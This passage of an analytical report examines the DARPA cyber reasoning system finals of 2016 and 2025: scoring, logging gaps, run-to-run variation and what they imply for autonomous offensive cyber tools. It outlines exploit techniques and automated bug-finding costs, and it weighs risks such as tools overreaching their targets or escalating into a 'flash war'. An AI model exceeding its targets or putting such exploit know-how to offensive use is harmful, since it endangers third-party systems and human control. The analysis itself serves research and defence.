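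RoboDuck would not have needed a large improvement in accuracy to keep second place. Suppose its entire loss came from challenges where a third of its submissions were accurate. Leaving out half of the wrong submissions would have raised its accuracy on those challenges to 50 percent. The multiplier would then have taken away 6.25 percent of the score instead of 19.8 percent, reducing the loss from 16.3 points to about 5.2. RoboDuck would have finished with 221.8 points, just ahead of Buttercup.

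Theori had the formula before the final and could have done this calculation for any number of duplicates. But it could not have known how many duplicates RoboDuck would produce on unfamiliar software, or that Buttercup would stop after phase 3 and leave the two scores so close.

### Shadowsocks and other possible surprises

The best candidate for an unscripted action involves five nearly identical flaws in shadowsocks-libev. Three systems patched flaws there for which they had no PoV, although two of the three needed a PoV before they could write any patch. Zhang and colleagues don't name the systems in their text, but they explain that some systems recognised the repeated mistake and repaired every instance together.

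The same thing could happen in the login program. Suppose it copies the user's name, email address and city without checking their lengths. The system has a PoV only for the name, so its code prompts a model to repair that crash. The model finds the same mistake in the other two copies and adds three checks. The system has still followed the rule that requires a PoV, because it had one for the name. Unless the model's instructions told it to look for similar mistakes, repairing the other two was the model's choice. A careful programmer would do the same, and the builders would probably have expected it of a good model, even if they couldn't say when it would earn them points.

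The way teams grouped crashes could also explain this result. Every team grouped similar crashes and tried to submit only one PoV from each group. A system that treated these five flaws as one could have found crashes for several of them, submitted one, and tested its patch against the rest. The repair loop would then have made the model fix flaws for which the contest database shows no PoV. Of the four systems that needed a PoV to write a patch, three (Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster) grouped crashes with a method from ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing software. At least one of the two systems must therefore have used this method, which would merge these flaws because it groups crashes by function.

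A researcher could settle this by checking the records of which crashes the patching model received. If those records are missing, the researcher could rerun the patching step with a single PoV and count how often the model repairs all five flaws.

Theori describes a smaller surprise in which RoboDuck's fuzzers sometimes crashed the target before its PoV agents could, using inputs the agents had tried. Theori had written the rule that shared those inputs with the fuzzers, so the only unexpected part was that the fuzzers succeeded first.

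In FuzzingBrain, a language model may have made even some of the scripted choices. The team produced more than 90 percent of the code by "vibe coding", which means telling a model what the program should do and largely accepting what it writes. FuzzingBrain's strategies were 23 separate Python scripts. If a model wrote a rule in one of them and nobody read it closely, the team may not know the rule exists. They could still predict its effects by reading or testing the script, which is harder to do with a decision that a model makes during the contest.

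No model in these cases invented a new way to gain points, as Mayhem's builders did when they thought of sending crashing inputs as a bluff. The 2025 rules also gave the systems fewer chances to do so, because they had no opponents to deceive.

### What the logs leave out

Even with the full contest database, Zhang and colleagues usually could not tell why a system had succeeded or failed on a particular flaw. The teams had left out some logs to keep their systems fast, and they weren't required to record events in order across hundreds of simultaneous jobs. If a log contains a new crash, a rejected patch and a submitted patch, but no reliable order, nobody can tell whether the crash led the system to write the submitted patch or came after it.

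Even complete logs would not always show whether a language model was needed to find a flaw. An agent may write an input that almost reaches a flaw, and a fuzzer may then change two bytes and cause the crash. The fuzzer might never have found the flaw without the agent's input, or it might have found it by itself an hour later. RoboDuck also stops the other models once one succeeds, so there is no record of whether they were about to succeed too.

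Some decisions by language models are easier to follow than a fuzzer's random changes. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) goes through the logs of individual agents, which record step by step what each agent looked up and tried. The logs from Theori's test runs come to more than 100 gigabytes, so people can read only a small selection. A model's written reasons also may not be what produced its choice. To test a stated reason, a researcher would have to change the relevant fact and see whether the model chose differently.

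Even the general descriptions of the systems are somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked the teams how their systems worked, but relied on the submitted code where it conflicted with the answers. They sent the descriptions to all seven teams, and three confirmed them.

### Variation between runs

Each system played the final once. The three rehearsals don't count as repeats, because they used different challenges and the teams kept changing their systems. No one seems to have published repeated runs of a complete finalist system on the same challenges, so it is unknown how much its score varies from run to run.

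The scores probably varied a good deal. Fuzzers make random changes to inputs, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Theori found that a model's rating of the same report could change from one request to the next, and attributed this to how providers schedule work inside large models. The timing of parallel jobs also adds variation, because a patch that finishes a minute earlier can stop another agent's work.

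The builders used some of this variation deliberately. BugBuster's patching agent had 16 combinations of prompt content and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Three independent attempts that each have a 50 percent chance of success have an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success. But attempts with the same model are rarely independent, and even three different models will all fail if they make the same mistake about the code.

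The laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues come closest to a measurement, but a flaw counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. A flaw that an agent repairs only a third of the time therefore has about a 70 percent chance of being recorded the same way as one that it repairs every time. The published totals are higher than a single run would usually give, but they don't show by how much.

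Because the code is public, other researchers could rerun the finalists' systems if the same models are still available. In the final, RoboDuck used $31,800 of computing and model time, and Buttercup used $39,600. Three more runs of RoboDuck would cost about $95,000, or more if it kept working past phase 4. Running both systems several times would show whether RoboDuck's 7-point lead before the penalty was larger than the normal difference between two runs of the same system.

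## What the contests can say about offensive operations

Nearly all the public evidence on how cyber reasoning systems behave when nobody can intervene comes from the two finals, each held only once. Some people have still drawn conclusions from them about cyber operations, in which a state breaks into another state's computers to spy on them, disable them or damage what they control.

The pessimistic argument is that an autonomous attack tool would resemble the finalists' systems and work under similar conditions, alone and on software it had never seen. It would therefore fail as they did, by stopping without warning, acting on wrong readings, or producing a faulty result that passed its own checks. On this view, a commander who launched such a tool could not know what it would do.

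The same premises can also support optimism. If the systems and conditions in the contests are like those in real operations, then success in the contests should carry over too, and at least one general thought it would.

### A general's reading of the 2016 final

Ed Cardon, a lieutenant general who led the US Army's cyber forces from 2013 to 2016, was in the audience when Mayhem won. According to a Center for Public Integrity article on military hacking, for which he was interviewed, the final impressed him because senior officials had often refused to approve operations when he described how uncertain the results were. DARPA was already developing Plan X, software for planning and managing such operations. Cardon thought that combining it with a machine like Mayhem was "how you would conduct operations".

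Plan X later became Project IKE, which estimates an attack's chance of success as a percentage. Its developers also wanted it to give commanders a figure for the risk to civilian networks. According to the article, Mayhem's performance helped convince Pentagon leaders that IKE could be automated further. If the odds were good, commanders could in principle let IKE proceed without further human decisions, but they had not yet done so.

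Mayhem's win is poor evidence for this. It stopped playing after about 40 of the 96 rounds, though most of the audience didn't know that, according to the article. It won on its early lead and did almost nothing more until the last round, contrary to the article's claim that it came back to life and won. The final also produced no figures of the kind IKE needs. It measured how often seven particular machines could exploit small programs written for the event, but not the risk to anyone else.

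The article treats Mayhem as an example of machine learning, whose answers people can't easily explain, but Brumley describes a more conventional system in which people wrote the rules for using fuzzing and symbolic execution. By his count, fuzzing found 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found the other 33 percent. There is no sign that a learned model contributed to Mayhem's slowdown. The final therefore provides little evidence about whether machine learning is too unpredictable for military use.

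Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who writes on cyber operations, warns in the same article that people tend to trust a number because a computer produced it. He is writing about machine learning in general, not about the contests. But Mechanical Phish, which used no machine learning in its decisions, made the same mistake when it withdrew good patches because of faulty performance readings.

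### What an attack needs besides an exploit

An offensive operation starts with finding out which computers are on a network and where they are weak. The attackers then exploit a weakness and use the access they gain, often by watching quietly for a long time. The 2016 systems did only the exploitation step. DARPA's server gave them the programs, and the organisers launched the attacks. The 2025 systems did less, because an input that crashed the program was enough to demonstrate a flaw.

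Even the exploits of 2016 came from a short list of methods. Mechanical Phish, which exploited more programs than any other machine, could use four types of crash, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. An input could overwrite the address of the next instruction, control where the program read from memory, control where it wrote, or corrupt a table of function addresses. For the login program, the machine would put its own instructions in the 64-byte space, point the return address at them, and use a solver to calculate a message that did both.

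Before exploiting a flaw, a skilled person often uses other features of the program to arrange its memory so that the flaw becomes useful. Mechanical Phish couldn't do this. It depended on its fuzzer happening to find a crash with the memory already in a suitable state.

The search for flaws carries over better from the contests to offensive operations. In the study of Debian programs, Mayhem's computing cost 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. Brumley compares this with a hacker who earned $145,000 at a 2016 competition for three new browser vulnerabilities. The comparison favors Mayhem, because companies spend much more on protecting browsers than on most Debian programs. Still, the study shows that automatic exploitation was already possible outside the contests.

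Attack tools built today may also differ from the finalists. Zhang and colleagues cite the large advances of early 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. A tool built on such a model might need less of the scheduling and submission code that failed in 2025. It would then depend more on the model's judgement, which the 2025 builders mostly kept within narrow limits. Zhang and colleagues warn that systems made only of language models still invent facts and give different results from run to run.

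### Conditions that kept the attacks in bounds

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the 2016 machines with the cars in DARPA's first self-driving contest, held in a desert. Machines built for DECREE's seven system calls would have struggled with real software, just as those cars would have struggled in a city.

The referee made an even bigger difference for attackers. DARPA's server launched every attack on an isolated network, so a machine could not pick the wrong victim and its exploit could not spread. Real attacks have no such protection. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread from the plant to computers across the internet.

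Neither final measured collateral damage, because there were no bystanders to harm. To measure it, the organisers would have had to put other systems on the network, give the competing machines an incentive to leave them alone, and count how often those systems were affected anyway.

The closest thing to collateral damage came in 2016, when Team Shellphish's trap for rivals' emulators froze the audience display. A real attack can harm a third party in the same way if both the third party and the target run the same software. But one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen.

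The 2016 contest also didn't penalize failed attacks, so the machines could attack any number of times. In a real operation, a failed attempt can reveal who is attacking and let the defender study the code. The Center for Public Integrity reports that secrecy matters so much that even hints about a piece of attack code can make it useless. A tool built for real operations would need different attack rules, so the 2016 rules are a poor guide to how it would behave.

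The 2025 final is even less informative about offensive operations, because no system attacked another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could have systems attack their competitors' patches, and could test whether a system can write its own harnesses and handle any build method. The organisers supplied the harnesses in 2025, so even the defensive work was only partly autonomous.

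The ban on human help made the contests harder than many real operations would be. In the 2015 qualifier, teams could watch and restart their systems, as long as they learned nothing from the programs. If the final had allowed this, Mayhem's breakdown might have lasted only a few rounds.

After the 2016 final, Mechanical Phish also helped Shellphish's human players in DEF CON's Capture the Flag tournament. It recorded the inputs they gave a program and started its own search from them, which let it reach parts of the program it couldn't reach alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. Mechanical Phish's builders concluded that a machine could run the analysis and hand small tasks to people. A military could do the same, unless the operation moved too fast for people to help.

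### Which failures would recur

A failure seen in the contests should recur in other systems where the same cause is present. Backlogs, full disks and crashed schedulers can affect any large system that runs for a long time on unfamiliar work, so they would probably affect an attack tool too. A tool that stops may do no harm, but it could also leave a target half changed, with nobody in control of the access it had gained. The contests couldn't test these outcomes because the machines sent their submissions to a referee.

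An attack tool is less likely to repeat the needless patching in the same form, because it would face different tradeoffs. But it would still have to guess what its opponents had found, and might guess as badly as Team Shellphish did.

Misread results would probably be a bigger problem in an offensive operation than in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, where DARPA's server at least sent the machines their scores. A real target doesn't report whether an attack worked, and a defender may deliberately make a failed attack look successful.

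An exploit can pass its tests and still have unwanted side effects, like the faulty patches of 2025, when the tests for libavif did not detect the wrong colours. A tool can run an exploit on a copy of the target to check whether it gives control, but it can't easily check for side effects on a system it has never seen.

Another worry is that autonomous systems could react to each other and escalate a conflict before people can stop it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, asks whether this could lead to a "flash war", similar to the flash crashes in which trading programs drive prices down within moments. His example comes from stock markets, not from the contests. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) describes his wider concern as a tipping point at which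 war becomes too fast and complex for people to follow.

The 2016 final put seven machines in one game, each both attacking and defending, and they did not escalate. Successful attacks became rarer after the first 30 rounds. This is only slightly reassuring, because the final had little in common with a flash crash. Each round lasted more than five minutes, all attacks went through the referee, and the scoring gave a machine no reason to retaliate against its attackers. The machines' rules interacted in ways nobody expected, but the effects stayed small.

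A military could collect much better evidence than two finals provide. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that useful data for AI can come from normal operations, experiments or self-play, where a system practises against itself. Testers could simulate thousands of contests on networks that include uninvolved systems, and count how often a tool stopped working or strayed beyond its targets. The results would only be as good as the simulation, as Trail of Bits learned in 2015 when it relied on its own measuring tools.

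### The 2025 systems on live projects

People have since used some of the 2025 systems on current software, which gives more direct evidence on whether the systems' abilities carry over. All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than six months later the systems were largely unusable outside their original teams. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage in a cloud environment that no longer existed. Four teams had published versions or instructions for running their systems locally, and Trail of Bits had a version of Buttercup for laptops.

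Chin and colleagues built a common platform, OSS-CRS, and moved Atlantis's three bug-finding systems onto it. Each move took between one and a little over four person-days. Several of the researchers had been on Team Atlanta and knew the code, so people new to it would need longer. The researchers also found that assumptions from the contest, such as fixed folder layouts or particular tool versions, often did not hold for other projects.

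They ran the resulting system on eight open-source projects of 3,000 to 1.96 million lines. Each run had half of a 32-core machine, 24 hours and $50 for language models. The runs found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. The language models cost at most $400 for all eight projects, so attackers could afford the search as easily as defenders.

When Chin and colleagues wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs, confirmed a fourth and not yet replied to the other six reports. Many maintainers have little time for such reports. The curl project closed its bug bounty programme after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them valid bug reports without patches. Chin and colleagues therefore checked every patch by hand before sending it.

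People also checked the flaws from the final itself before maintainers received them. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reviews the results for OSTIF, which helped coordinate the reports. Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, two more than Zhang and colleagues count. Some turned out not to matter for security. For example, the documentation of Apache POI warns users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so its maintainers don't treat such a failure as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the bugs, but the project hadn't fixed it.

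Some projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this is probably because the teams had already given them the fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs again. She names six affected projects, which contain only ten of the 25 flaws that Zhang and colleagues list. The other 15 were in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. She doesn't explain the difference, but some of these 15 may have been among the flaws that did not qualify. She recommends that systems check a finding against a project's documentation before reporting it, which none of the scoring in 2025 required.

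Woeste also gives figures for later searches by three of the teams:

| Team | Vulnerabilities found | Projects | Confirmed or fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | not given | not given | not given |

Maintainers had confirmed just over two-thirds of the finds in the first two rows. That is a good result, since some of the others may have been waiting for an answer. But the figures don't show how many false alarms the teams discarded first, or how often maintainers adopted a machine's patch. Woeste says only that several reports of flaws from the final included a patch, and a bug counts as fixed even if the maintainer wrote the repair.

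The systems can find real flaws outside the contest when people choose the projects, repair the setup and check the results. This supports the optimist's argument as it applies to a tool that people supervise, but it is weak evidence about one that runs alone, because in these searches somebody could deal with a full disk or a bad patch.

### The case for defence at machine speed

DARPA's managers draw lessons for defence. In the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, calls the amount of insecure old software a problem "beyond human scale". Kathleen Fisher, who ran the office responsible for the contest, says that many participants had expected traditional program analysis to win and came to see how much AI added. She puts the cost at $152 per successful task.

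The cost per task is hard to interpret because Fisher doesn't say what counts as a task. The seven teams spent about $359,000, which would pay for roughly 2,360 tasks at that price. By DARPA's count, they patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, or about $6,600 per distinct flaw. That figure is high because seven systems were working on the same flaws. Neither the cost per task nor the cost per flaw includes the time people need to check patches, which matters because some patches that pass every automatic test are wrong.

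Andrew Carney, the programme manager, says the scoreboard reflects how the teams performed in the contest but not what their systems can do. The systems' later finds support him. But when a system runs unattended, its breakdowns matter as much as its potential, and an organisation that followed his advice to start using the tools would still need people to run them.

Michael Brown of Trail of Bits argues that defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker has to succeed only once, and that AI finally gives defenders the scale they need. DARPA similarly says that the technology will give defenders an edge.

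Attackers can use the same systems, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt them to produce exploits. They answer that the systems also write patches, and that defenders benefit if they can repair flaws before attackers use them. But an attacker needs only to search for flaws, and can check a crash by running the input again. A defender also needs a correct patch, a maintainer to accept it and users to install it. In 2025 the systems were better at finding flaws than at repairing them.

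Defenders have the advantage of being able to search their code before they release it. Turning a crash into a working attack also takes further work, and the 2025 contest didn't measure how well the systems could do that. The results show that defenders can find and repair flaws faster than they used to, but not that they have gained on attackers, because the contest had no attackers.

In *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026), Bahrami, Chang and colleagues compare AI-enabled cyber operations with physical weapons. Bahrami was a technical adviser to the AI Cyber Challenge, but the contest can't show whether the comparison holds, because it measured no physical effects.

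### Failing by doing too much

The contest systems mostly failed by doing too little or by making bad repairs, and their mistakes stayed inside the competition. An attack tool could also fail by doing too much, for example by breaking into a real organisation's computers during a misconfigured test. The finals give little idea of how likely this is, because the organisers closed off nearly every route to an outside system and the builders wrote most of the decisions about what to attack or submit into ordinary code.
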